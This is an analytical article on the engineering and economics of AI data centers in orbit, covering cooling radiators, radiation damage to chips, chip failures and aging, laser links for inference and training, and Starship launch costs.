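At Davos, Musk described a radiator in space as a "very efficient cooling system", and in June he said cooling was "much easier in space than it is on Earth". He has a good case if efficiency means using little electricity. A radiator needs no power to radiate, and AI1 would need no chillers or cooling towers. If the pumps work against twice atmospheric pressure and waste half their power, they need a little over a kilowatt to move 3 liters of coolant a second, or about 1% of what the computers use. SpaceX says its satellites cut the power overhead of cooling "by an order of magnitude". A large saving is plausible, though the company does not give the ground-based figure it used for comparison.

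"Easier" is hard to defend as a description of the cooling equipment in orbit. A rack in a building can pass its heat to a shared water supply, while AI1 needs a 110-square-meter panel that survives launch, unfolds correctly and holds its coolant for years without repairs.

Some critics, by contrast, overstate the difficulty of cooling. One, nanoscale views, concluded that orbital data centers make no sense with present or near-future technology, partly because a vacuum insulates so well. The heat does have to leave as radiation, but the calculation above puts the necessary panel at roughly 100 square meters, less than a fifth of the area of AI1's solar array. If SpaceX can build and unfold the array, the size of the radiator should not stop it. Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, more cautiously wrote that cooling may be the industry's biggest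 obstacle.

The example in Turyshev's study needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface for each megawatt of computing, or 300 for 120 kilowatts. SpaceX's AI1 has 220 square meters, counting both faces, which suggests that its radiator is about a quarter too small. *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026), which reported on the study, called the physical constraints "prohibitive", but the study does not suggest that cooling is impossible.

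Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026) worked from the same law and found cooling "definitely doable". Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimated that light carbon-fiber radiators could shed 170–360 watts per kilogram, while radiators from the space station's era shed about 13. Radiators for AI1's 132 kilowatts would weigh about 10 tons with the older technology and 370–780 kg with the newer. Forethought expects thermal hardware to make up only 2–5% of an orbital data center's total cost, but notes that nobody has deployed radiators this good at the necessary scale. Cooling is physically possible, but the difficulty is making the hardware light and reliable enough.

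### Combining the solar panel, chips and radiator

AI1 gathers its chips in one place, which keeps the connections between them short but requires pumps to carry all the heat to a separate radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes spreading the chips across thousands of small computers strung along a cable several kilometers long. Each computer would use 2 kilowatts and have its own solar panels, water loop and radiator. The radiator would measure about 2 by 3 meters and weigh about 5 kg, and the electronics would stay at about 80°C. A puncture in one loop would disable 2 kilowatts of computing instead of threatening the whole satellite, but the satellite would need thousands of pumps.

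Gaalema and colleagues, at the University of Austin, propose a satellite cooled without pumps. It would have about 16,000 panels, each 1.7 meters square and 6.4 mm thick, with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips drawing a kilowatt in between. The radiator is a vapor chamber, a thin sealed space containing a little water. The water evaporates next to the chips, spreads as vapor and condenses on the cooler parts of the back wall, releasing its heat there. A mesh then draws the liquid back to the chips, much as a paper towel soaks up water.

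| Design | Radiator panel per kilowatt of computing | Temperature | How heat reaches the radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI1 | 0.9 m² | Radiator about 63°C (estimated) | Pumped liquid |
| Bargatin and colleagues | 3 m² | Electronics about 80°C | Pumped water in each small computer |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 2.9 m² | Radiator about 35°C, chips about 41°C | Water vapor, without pumps |

The combined panel needs a large radiator because it runs cool and sheds heat from only one side. But a solar panel needs a supporting structure anyway, and here the radiator provides it. The whole panel, including chips, weighs an estimated 3.1 kg per square meter, about half as much as the space station's newest solar arrays, which carry no chips. A complete satellite would weigh about 150 tons, supply 16 megawatts to its chips and fit in one Starship. That is about 112 kilowatts per ton, compared with 70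 for AI1. The cooler chips could also run at least 25% faster than chips cooled by 60°C coolant.

The radiator temperature looks realistic. Gaalema and colleagues allowed only 12 watts per square meter for infrared from the Earth, half what they calculated elsewhere for the same 1,000 km orbit. But even with 54 watts per square meter, the estimate used above for 600 km, the radiator would warm only to about 42°C.

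The mass estimate is less secure because it assumes custom versions of almost every part, including chips and thin solar cells that still need radiation tests. A vapor chamber can carry heat only about a meter, which limits each panel to about 2 meters square. The chamber also has to survive the change from air pressure to vacuum during launch. Gaalema and colleagues have not yet simulated the cooling in three dimensions. They rank the structure as a more urgent risk because the unrolled satellite would be 2.2 km long and only about 20 meters wide. They have not worked out how it would twist or how to keep it flat.

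## Radiation, breakdowns and aging chips

A satellite's chips have to work for years without repairs, in much stronger radiation than on the ground. In low Earth orbit, most of this radiation is fast protons, which come from the Sun or circle in the Earth's magnetic field, and cosmic rays from outside the solar system. The atmosphere stops nearly all of this radiation before it reaches the ground.

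### Slow damage and sudden errors

Total-dose damage builds up over years. Passing particles leave electric charge in the thin insulating layers of a chip's transistors, gradually changing the voltage at which the transistors switch. They leak current, slow down and may eventually stop working. Engineers measure the absorbed energy in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram) or krad (thousands of rads).

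A single-event effect is sudden and occurs when one particle leaves a dense trail of charge in the silicon. The charge can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, leaving the chip undamaged but holding a wrong number. If the particle hits a control circuit, the chip may freeze until it restarts. In the worst case, known as latchup, the trail opens a path for a large current, which can burn out the circuit unless the power is cut quickly.

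### Google's beam test

As part of Project Suncatcher, a proposed cluster of satellites, Google tested whether ordinary AI chips could tolerate these conditions. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers put Google's Trillium chip and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran at full power while they tested its memory, arithmetic units and a complete AI model. The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rads a minute, so a chip could receive five years' worth of radiation in about six hours at the lowest rate or 45 seconds at the highest.

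The team expected a chip in Suncatcher's orbit, behind 10 mm of aluminum, to absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The most sensitive part was the high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. It began to show irregularities in stress tests at 2,000 rads, 2.7 times the expected five-year dose. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, which only one chip received.

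Slow damage therefore looks manageable behind a shield that thick. Sudden errors were more frequent. The table shows the average time between faults at 150 rads a year, calculated from the team's measurements.

| Fault | Average dose between faults | Average time between faults in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the AI chip's calculations | 17 rads | 6 weeks |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
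| Crash from the host server's memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Crash from the host server's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

A silent error is a wrong result that no check catches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that silent errors would affect about one answer in 3 million on a chip that answers one request a second. They considered this probably acceptable for inference but said the effect on training needed more study. If 10,000 chips were training one model at these rates, a silent error would occur somewhere about every six minutes, and an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 minutes. A silent error could spread as the chips exchanged results, and an uncorrectable memory error could stop the whole job.

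The test used only protons. Cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which leave denser trails and are more likely to cause latchup. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* describes a heavy-ion test in which a GPU made for cars lost performance gradually instead of failing outright. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) The researchers said their testing was not yet exhaustive. Bargatin and colleagues cite NASA studies in which commercial GPUs absorbed up to 6 krad without permanent failure, though they sometimes needed a reset. These results are encouraging, but none is for Rubin, the much larger Nvidia chip SpaceX plans to use in AI1.

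### What protection costs

Shielding adds mass to a satellite. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so enclosing a one-meter cube would take 162 kg, about 8% of AI1's implied mass of 2.1 tons. Cold plates and other parts already around the chips could provide some of this protection. In the design by Bargatin and colleagues, the cooling water also serves as a shield.

A thinner shield would save weight but shorten the memory's life. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5 krad at 600 km behind 3.5 mm of aluminum. At that rate, memory like Trillium's would reach 2 krad, the dose at which Google first saw irregularities, after two years. At 1,200 km the five-year dose rises to 12–20 krad behind a few millimeters of shielding, so a higher orbit would need a heavier shield or memory that tolerates more radiation.

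Aluminum does much less to prevent sudden errors, because the most energetic particles pass through it. The protons in Google's beam could travel through about 18 mm of aluminum. Software and extra circuits have to handle the remaining errors.

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits, which takes an eighth more memory, and can repair one wrong bit in each group or detect two. The computer also has to read through its memory regularly, a process called scrubbing, to repair single errors before a second one hits the same group. These checks do not cover the arithmetic, however. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced the silent errors in their test to the chip's logic circuits and the memory built into the processor. Running every calculation twice and comparing the results would catch most silent errors but halve the chip's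 useful output. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends repeating only critical calculations and adjusting the protection as the radiation risk changes along the orbit.

Restarts cost time. During a long job, a computer regularly saves its progress, and after a fault it returns to the last saved point. Turyshev estimates the share of computing time lost as

*s*/*t* + *R*(*r* + *t*/2)

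where *s* is the time each save takes, *t* is the time between saves, *r* is the recovery time and *R* is the rate of faults. The last term is *t*/2 because a fault strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. For example, suppose a save takes one minute every hour, recovery takes five minutes and there is one fault a day. Saving uses 1.7% of the time and faults waste 2.4%, for a total loss of about 4%.

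The loss also depends on how many chips each fault stops. AI1's computer is based on a rack with 72 GPUs. At Trillium's error rate, those GPUs would have about 245 uncorrectable memory errors a year in total. If each error stopped the whole rack for an hour, the satellite would lose 2.8% of its computing time, compared with about 0.04% if it stopped only the affected chip. Rubin chips have far more memory than Trillium, so their error rate could be considerably higher.

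Manufacturers can also harden a chip against radiation by changing its design or materials. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) rules this out for orbital AI because hardened chips are expensive, slower and several generations behind. It says Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two chips, whereas *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) cites Starlink as proof that a large constellation can manage without expensive hardened processors. A satellite could still use a small hardened chip to supervise and restart ordinary AI chips.

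### AI chips that have flown

In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60 kg satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a GPU designed for data centers. The satellite's main purpose was to test whether such a chip could work reliably in space, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud says that in December the satellite trained NanoGPT, a very small language model, on the complete works of Shakespeare and ran a version of Google's Gemini. The satellite later began processing radar data for another satellite company, Capella Space.

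The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reported that one of Starcloud's Nvidia GPUs, an A6000, failed during launch. Shaking and acceleration can break a computer before radiation has time to harm it.

In November 2026, Musk described an Nvidia chip on a satellite as "working fine." If he meant the H100 on Starcloud-1, that chip has lasted about a year. This is good evidence that a data-center GPU can survive in orbit, but very weak evidence of how often such chips fail. A chip with a 30% chance of failing each year would still have a 70% chance of surviving the first. To estimate a failure rate, engineers would need the operating hours, errors and restarts of hundreds of chips. Starcloud planned to launch a second satellite in October 2026 with several GPUs, including one from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

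On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its 72-GPU Vera Rubin computer for orbit. NVIDIA designed it with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026) and is aiming for a third of the mass and volume of the ground version. A rigid board replaces the cables between the GPUs, which should leave fewer connections to shake loose during launch. NVIDIA calls the design "space-qualified", but only a long flight with many chips can establish how often they fail in orbit.

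### Failures that nobody can repair

Chips also fail on the ground, where a technician can replace them. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 3–6% of GPUs in ground clusters need human attention each year. Some of those faults may be as simple as a loose connection, but in orbit even that could disable a chip permanently.

If 5% of the working chips fail each year and none are repaired, 77% (0.95⁵) will still work after five years, or about 56 of AI1's 72 GPUs. On average, 88% of the chips would be working over the five years, so each year of chip operation would cost about 13% more than if none failed. Dividing the original price among only the surviving chips gives a 29% increase, which overstates the loss because it ignores the work the other chips did before they failed.

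| Yearly failure rate | Chips working after five years | Extra cost per surviving chip | Extra cost per year of chip operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 16% | 8% |
| 5% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| 6% | 73% | 36% | 16% |
| 10% | 59% | 69% | 29% |

These figures assume that radiation, launch and temperature changes do not raise the failure rate above the rate on the ground. Musk's plan to run chips on Earth first and launch the survivors would lower the rate by removing early failures. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this testing would add only about 1% to the cost of the computers. The testing cannot prevent failures that start later, and the 3–6% range may already exclude some early failures.

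Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare chips the simplest solution. Nishball and colleagues assume 20% spares in orbit, compared with up to 5% on the ground. Those spares would replace all the chips lost over five years if up to 3.6% failed each year. If 5% failed each year, the satellite would end the five years with 93% of its intended number of working chips. Nishball and colleagues also assume that radiation makes the chips unavailable 5% of the time. Together, the spares and the lost time raise their estimate of the cost of useful computing in orbit by 26%, compared with about 5% on the ground.

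Losing chips reduces the power a satellite needs, so if AI1's solar array fell to 85% of its original output, it could still power the 77% of chips that remained. But chips share pumps, power converters and network switches, and a failure in one of these could disable many chips at once. Turyshev calculates that if whole satellites failed at a steady rate of 10% a year, each unit of computing they delivered over five years would cost 27% more. At 20% a year, it would cost 58% more.

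Musk has written that orbital computing would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs" (quoted by van Berkel). SpaceX would avoid paying for repairs, but it would have to pay for spare chips and replacement satellites. It would still have to operate the satellites and update their software.

### Replacing satellites as chips become outdated

AI chips lose value even when they keep working. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches space computing* reports Nvidia's claim that a Rubin GPU provides up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100 for inference in space. The H100 came out in 2022, four years before Rubin. The gain per watt is smaller because Rubin draws more power, and computing per watt matters most on a satellite with a fixed solar array. An old satellite could still answer requests but would do much less computing than a new one with the same sunlight.

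Turyshev adds aging to the failure calculation by assuming that the performance per watt of the best chips on the ground improves by about 20% a year. With satellites failing at 10% a year, the cost penalty over five years rises from 27% to 93%. Most of that increase would also occur on the ground, where the same formula gives a penalty of 58% for a chip that runs for five years without failing. The cost multiplier in orbit is therefore about 22% higher than on the ground (1.93 against 1.58), provided that the owner on the ground also keeps the chips for five years. Chips bound for orbit also age while they wait for assembly and launch. A six-month wait would use up a tenth of a five-year life.

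Supporters of orbital data centers can reply that satellites would be replaced on a schedule anyway. Van Berkel puts the design life of a satellite in low Earth orbit at about five years, and Nishball and colleagues use the same figure for AI computers in orbit and on the ground. Bargatin and colleagues also plan to bring their data centers down after about five years, because the processors will be outdated. If the chips are due for replacement by then, making a satellite last 15 years would have limited benefit, and SpaceX might do better to build cheap ones with shorter lives.

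This is a strong reply to the objection that chips wear out or become outdated, but it is weaker on cost, because SpaceX would have to replace the solar array, radiator and lasers along with the chips, and pay for another launch. On the ground, the building and its power supply can stay in use for about 15 years while the owner installs new computers. Covering the same period in orbit would take three satellites. A constellation of 11,700 AI1s would match SpaceX's ground capacity in June 2026. To keep it at full size, the company would have to launch about 2,300 replacements a year and dispose of as many old satellites.

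Nishball and colleagues expect chip production, more than electricity, to limit the growth of AI over the next few years. If chips were scarce, old ones would keep earning money for longer, which would favor satellites that last more than five years. But chips that failed early in orbit would also be harder to replace.

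## Data links, and which AI work could run in orbit

Working chips in orbit are useful only if data can travel to and from them. Latency is the delay before data arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry each second. Answering a question to Grok needs very little bandwidth and can tolerate some latency, but training a large model across many satellites needs enormous bandwidth.

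### One request to Grok

According to SpaceX's description, quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), lasers would carry traffic between the data-center satellites and Starlink satellites, and Starlink would exchange it with ground stations. The data-center satellites would use radio only as a backup.

If a Starlink customer in Nairobi asked Grok a question, the customer's antenna would send it by radio to a Starlink satellite about 550 km up. Lasers would relay it between satellites until it reached an AI1 in a dawn–dusk orbit, and the answer would return the same way. Someone with another internet provider would first need a cable connection to a Starlink ground station, which adds about 5 milliseconds each way for every 1,000 km of cable.

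The delay depends on the time of day, because these data-center satellites stay above the line between day and night. When it is dawn in Nairobi, that line passes over the city, but by noon it is about a quarter of the way around the world from there.

| Step | Delay at dawn | Delay at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna to Starlink satellite, up to 1,100 km | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Lasers to the data-center satellite | 3 ms (1,000 km) | 44 ms (13,000 km) |
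| Chips produce the first words | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Lasers back | 3 ms | 44 ms |
| Starlink satellite to antenna | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Total | 514 ms | 596 ms |

The half second for the chips is an assumption, and the noon route includes an extra 20% because the laser path would zigzag. Switching equipment and busy links would add further delay. Still, the journey takes less than a tenth of a second in both cases, and most users would not notice it in an answer that takes several seconds to write.

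A data center in orbit could even be faster to reach than a distant one on the ground. Light travels about 50% faster in a vacuum than in optical fiber, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, is about 13,400 km from Nairobi. A round trip through a perfectly straight cable would take 134 milliseconds, compared with 96 for the noon route through space. A data center in Kenya would be much faster to reach than either.

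The delay matters more for AI agents, which work through a task by repeatedly calling other programs. If an agent in orbit queried a database on the ground 50 times, one after another, the noon route would add about 5 seconds.

SpaceX's satellites in 30-degree orbits could shorten the data route for users near the equator. According to SpaceNews' *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*, the company wants these satellites to handle peaks in demand, and those in sun-synchronous orbits to do work that needs constant capacity.

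### Why training needs much faster links

During inference, the chips in one satellite can do all the work on a request, so only the question and the answer have to be sent to or from it. If an AI1 generated 100,000 tokens a second for all its users, at 4 bytes each, it would send about 3 megabits a second. A Starlink laser link carries up to 100 gigabits a second, about 30,000 times as much.

Training is different because the chips all work on the same model. In a common method, each rack of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. It then calculates how to change each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Before the next step, all the racks have to average their changes so that their copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, the racks exchange terabytes of data at every step, and the chips wait if the network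 is slow.

The table compares the speeds of several connections in one direction. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits.

| Connection | Terabytes per second |
|---|---|
| All 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, to one another | About 130 |
| One rack on the ground, to the rest of the data center | 7.2 |
| Suncatcher's target for one link between satellites | About 1.25 |
| Suncatcher's bench test | 0.1 |
| One Starlink laser link | 0.0125 |

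The first figure is Nvidia's rating for NVLink 6, the switch that connects the GPUs in the ground version of the rack. AI1 should come close to that speed if Nvidia's version for orbit keeps the same connections. The second figure is an assumption in van Berkel's study. Chips inside one satellite could exchange data about as quickly as chips in a rack on the ground, but a Starlink laser is nearly 600 times slower than the connection between one ground rack and the others.

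Introl, a data-center contractor, lists 200 gigabits a second for Starlink's current laser links and one terabit a second for the V3 satellites, which is still only 0.125 terabytes a second.

### Google's cluster of satellites

Project Suncatcher would solve this by flying its satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver at half the distance collects four times as much light. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that a 5-watt beam sent over 5,000 km would deliver at most 1.6 microwatts to a 10 cm telescope. The fast transceivers used in ground data centers would need about 240 microwatts to carry 24 channels of data at once. With a 10 cm telescope, they could receive enough light from up to about 300 km away to carry a total of 9.6 terabits a second.

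If the satellites flew even closer together, several beams could link the same pair. At a distance of 320 meters, 16 small telescopes could fit in the space of one 10 cm telescope. If each carried 9.6 terabits a second, the link would reach about 19 terabytes a second, more than the ground rack's 7.2 terabytes a second.

So far, the team has sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap on a laboratory bench, using off-the-shelf parts. That is eight times the speed of a Starlink link but only a twelfth of Suncatcher's target. The test also did not require aiming at a moving satellite. Over 5 km, the beam would have to stay within about 5 mm of its target. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say commercial laser terminals already point this accurately over much longer distances.

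The example cluster has 81 satellites within a kilometer of its center, at an altitude of 650 km. The distance between neighboring satellites would vary between about 100 and 200 meters. Because each satellite would follow a slightly different orbit, the cluster would stretch and shrink twice on each trip around the Earth. All the orbits take the same time, so the cluster would return to nearly its original shape at the end of each trip.

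The Earth's bulge at the equator would slowly disturb this pattern. By adjusting the cluster's shape slightly, the team reduced the correction needed to less than 3 meters per second a year for a satellite a kilometer from the center. This takes little propellant. For comparison, SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that each of its data-center satellites would reserve enough propellant for disposal to change its velocity by at least 50 meters per second.

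Small errors in speed are a greater difficulty. An error of just one centimeter per second along its orbit would put a satellite about 175 meters out of place after one orbit, enough to reach a neighbor. A satellite that lost control could endanger the cluster within hours. The spacing would be especially tight for satellites as large as the 70-meter AI1.

The cluster is also small for training a leading model. With 120 kilowatts of computing each, 81 satellites would supply 9.7 megawatts. According to van Berkel, the largest training runs use tens of megawatts, and their power use is growing 2.2-fold a year. At the same spacing, 8,000 satellites would form a cluster about 10 km in radius. If the correction grew in proportion to distance from the center, satellites at the edge would need corrections of up to 30 meters per second a year.

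SpaceX proposes quite different orbits. Its letter to the FCC lists up to 4,999 satellites in each of the lowest sun-synchronous orbital planes. Evenly spaced, they would be about 8.7 km apart, close enough for 9.6-terabit links by Google's calculation. But they would form a ring around the Earth, and all data passing between one half of the ring and the other would have to share two links. Links to other rings would help, but satellites at different heights take different times to circle the Earth, so their neighbors would keep changing.

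### A gigawatt in orbit and on the ground

Van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with 8,000 satellites, treating each satellite as one rack. He considered a flat grid of 89 by 90 satellites and a cube of 20 by 20 by 20, with neighbors a few hundred meters apart. The satellites would have Starlink-type lasers running at 100 gigabits a second.

His main measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can cross from one half of the network to the other. It is 28,800 terabytes per second on the ground, 10 in the cube and 2.25 in the flat grid. The ground network is faster because many layers of switches and cables connect every rack to every other, while each satellite links directly to only four or six others.

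Van Berkel's training example is a trillion-parameter model with batches of a million tokens. At 12 bytes per parameter, 12 terabytes must cross the network after each batch. The chips need about 3 milliseconds for the calculations. The ground network can move the data in 0.4 milliseconds, but the cube needs 1.2 seconds and the flat grid 5.3 seconds. Training would therefore be about 400 times slower in the cube and 1,800 times slower in the flat grid. Van Berkel calls his model crude and says only that training costs would rise more than a hundredfold.

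The laser speed and batch size that van Berkel assumes strongly affect his results. Batch size matters because larger batches give the chips more work between exchanges. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The table applies van Berkel's method to different combinations of laser speed and batch size.

| Links and batch size | Slowdown in the cube | Slowdown in the flat grid |
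|---|---|---|
| 100-gigabit links, 1 million tokens | 400 times | 1,800 times |
| 100-gigabit links, 16 million tokens | 25 times | 110 times |
| 10-terabit links, 1 million tokens | 4 times | 18 times |
| 10-terabit links, 16 million tokens | None | 1.1 times |

These figures are optimistic because the data might have to cross the middle of the network several times. They also leave out latency, which van Berkel estimates at 600 microseconds across the cube and 1,800 across the flat grid, compared with 4 on the ground. But they show that the hundredfold penalty comes mostly from using today's Starlink lasers.

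Putting more chips in each satellite would not solve the problem. If each satellite had eight times the computing power, the cube would shrink to 10 by 10 by 10, and only a quarter as many links would cross its middle. Van Berkel suggests adding satellites that act only as switches, to imitate the network on the ground. He sees no obvious alternative to averaging the changes across all the racks. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, however, point to research on training with less communication. In one method, DiLoCo, groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. Exchanging data once every 100 steps would cut the traffic a hundredfold, though the model might learn less from each step.

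Van Berkel concludes that training leading models cost-effectively in orbit is not credible within two or three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic. The shorter-term forecast is well supported, since an operator would have to keep thousands of satellites in formation and steer 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams. The ten-year forecast is less certain because faster links and larger batches could remove most of the bandwidth penalty.

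He found no network slowdown for inference if one satellite can do the whole job. The chips then spend most of their time waiting for data from their own memory, as they do on the ground. He estimated that serving a trillion-parameter model to many users takes "a handful of racks" today, but expects more efficient chips to fit this on one satellite. Memory capacity should not prevent this, since the model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have about 20 terabytes in total. A model too large for one satellite would again depend on the lasers.

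### The work that suits orbit

Processing images taken in space is the AI work best suited to orbit. The data are already there, and NVIDIA argues that satellites can save bandwidth by sending only the results to the ground. For example, a computer might turn a 10-gigabyte radar image into a 10-kilobyte list of ships. Starcloud-1's radar work for Capella Space is an early example of this kind of processing. However, a small chip on the imaging satellite may be enough for many of these tasks, and demand for it is unlikely to fill close to a million data-center satellites.

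Batch jobs, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, also suit orbit well. Nobody is waiting for each answer, so a satellite can pause in the Earth's shadow or restart after a fault. Each satellite can work on its own documents without exchanging data with the others. A million pages of plain text take up about 3 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in a quarter of a second, though large video collections would take much longer.

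Some training work resembles a batch job. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Satellites could generate the answers while a data center on the ground updated the model. Sending a one-terabyte update to a satellite would take at least 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

Chatbot requests suit orbit almost as well as batch jobs do, but users expect an answer at any hour, so the operator needs spare capacity for busy periods and failures. Training a leading model is the least suitable work, though a single satellite could train a small model or adapt an existing one.

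SpaceX mostly describes running inference in orbit. In its letter to the FCC, it said that a satellite's backup radio might send down "AI inference results for end users" before the satellite's disposal. According to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026), Starmind satellites will carry a computer called Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia also presents as a system for inference. Inference is a sensible choice given the network limits. But *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* notes that SpaceX does not explain in its prospectus which tasks would move to orbit first.

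Focusing on inference also limits the market. Van Berkel cites a McKinsey forecast that the world will add well under 100 gigawatts of data centers for inference in 2030. SpaceX's goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year exceeds that global forecast.

### A test for choosing orbit

Thummala and Falco (2026), in *When to compute in space*, propose a two-stage method for deciding where a spacecraft's computing should happen. The options include the spacecraft's own computer, an orbital data center, a ground station and an ordinary data center. An engineer first rules out any option that is too slow, too unreliable, too inaccurate, too expensive or illegal, however well it does on other measures.

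The engineer then scores the remaining options:

*U* = Σ*ws* / Σ*w* − *λ*(1 − *φ*)

Here *s* is an option's score on one measure, from 0 to 1, and *w* is that measure's weight, or importance. The first term is the weighted average of the known scores. The second is a penalty for missing information, where *φ* is the share of the total weight on measures with known scores and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The option with the highest *U* ranks first.

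In the paper's first example, a spacecraft has to detect a computer intrusion within 250 milliseconds. The ground station takes 600 milliseconds and the ordinary data center 320, so neither qualifies. The orbital data center then outscores the spacecraft's own computer by 0.745 to 0.742, but that result looks like an error. The spacecraft's computer led by 0.806 to 0.801 before the penalty, and the penalty should have been equal because both options had scores for the same eight measures.

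The second example compares places to train a model, using invented figures for a system like Suncatcher. A ground data center with Google's chips scores 0.784 and the satellites score 0.675. Thummala and Falco assumed that training would cost $10 per unit in orbit and $12 on the ground, but the ground data center's better reliability and lower latency outweighed its higher price. Different weights could reverse the result, so the method is more useful for showing an engineer's assumptions than for deciding whether orbit is better.

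For a typical chatbot request, data centers in orbit and on the ground could both be fast and accurate enough. The choice between them would then depend mainly on reliability and the cost of each answer.

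## Launching the satellites on Starship

SpaceX's Falcon rockets could not launch enough chips for the planned data centers. In 2025 they put 2,213 metric tons into orbit, according to SpaceX. At AI1's implied mass of 2.1 tons, a gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 satellites weighing 17,900 tons in total. Launching them at the 2025 rate would take eight years. If the satellites lasted five years, the constellation would never get much beyond 0.6 gigawatts, because from then on new satellites would only replace old ones.

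Starship is supposed to remove this limit. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tons with both stages reused, and it is designing later versions to carry twice as much. Falcon 9 can carry about 23 tons, but only if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without full reusability, the company expects to launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

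### What reuse saves

The booster lifts the rocket off the ground and separates after a few minutes. The upper stage then carries the satellites into orbit. It is much harder to recover than the booster because it returns at orbital speed and needs a heat shield for re-entry.

The cost per kilogram of a reusable rocket is roughly

(*B*/*b* + *S*/*s* + *F*) / *m*

where *B* and *S* are the costs of building the booster and the upper stage, *b* and *s* are the number of flights each one makes, *F* is the cost of fuel, repairs and staff for one flight, and *m* is the payload in kilograms. The table uses hypothetical costs of $60 million for the booster, $40 million for the upper stage and $10 million for each flight, with a payload of 100 tons.

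| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost of one launch | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $110 million | $1,100 |
| 20 | 1 | $53 million | $530 |
| 20 | 5 | $21 million | $210 |
| 20 | 20 | $15 million | $150 |
| 100 | 100 | $11 million | $110 |

If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the discarded upper stage accounts for three-quarters of the launch cost, so most of the remaining saving comes from reusing the upper stage too. Once each stage has flown about 20 times, the cost of building it hardly matters, and most of the launch cost comes from the flight itself. If repairs raised the cost per flight from $10 million to $30 million, the launch in the fourth row would cost $350 per kilogram instead of $150. Recovering the rocket would therefore save much less if SpaceX had to rebuild it between flights.

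The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as engineers and launch pads, which SpaceX has to pay however often it flies. The company spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025. At 100 tons a flight, the same annual spending would add $167 per kilogram if spread over 180 flights a year, but $3 if spread over 10,000.

### Costs, prices and the hundredfold claim

The price SpaceX charges customers for a launch includes its profit on top of the cost, and depends on what rival companies charge. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, so it has little need to pass savings on. When it launches its own satellites, it pays only the cost. Cheap launches could therefore make orbital computing worthwhile for SpaceX years before they do for a company like Google, unless Google could get a similar price.

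The prospectus gives a NASA figure of about $2,700 per kilogram for Falcon 9, compared with a historical average of $18,500. At the rocket's maximum payload of 23 tons, that comes to about $62 million a launch, so a customer gets the $2,700 price only by filling the rocket completely. Most launches carry much less. SpaceX averaged about 13 tons across its 165 orbital launches in 2025, and at $62 million a launch the price would be about $4,600 per kilogram. Some of those rockets carried light satellites or astronauts, so 13 tons is not Falcon 9's limit with a reusable booster.

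Musk promised at Davos that launch costs would fall a hundredfold. Starting from Falcon 9's $2,700 per kilogram, that would mean $27, but his own target of about $220 would be only a twelvefold fall. The promise makes sense if he was starting from the older rockets, which is the comparison used in the prospectus. There, SpaceX aims to cut the cost by at least 99% from the historical average, to $185 per kilogram or less.

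This also explains most of the apparent disagreement with Johnsen, whose tenfold cut from Falcon 9 would lower the price to $270, fairly close to Musk's $220. Applying "a hundredfold" cut to today's Falcon 9 price would instead give about $27, roughly an eighth of Musk's figure.

### Starship in December 2026

Starship has made four test flights in 2026, and the last two reached orbit.

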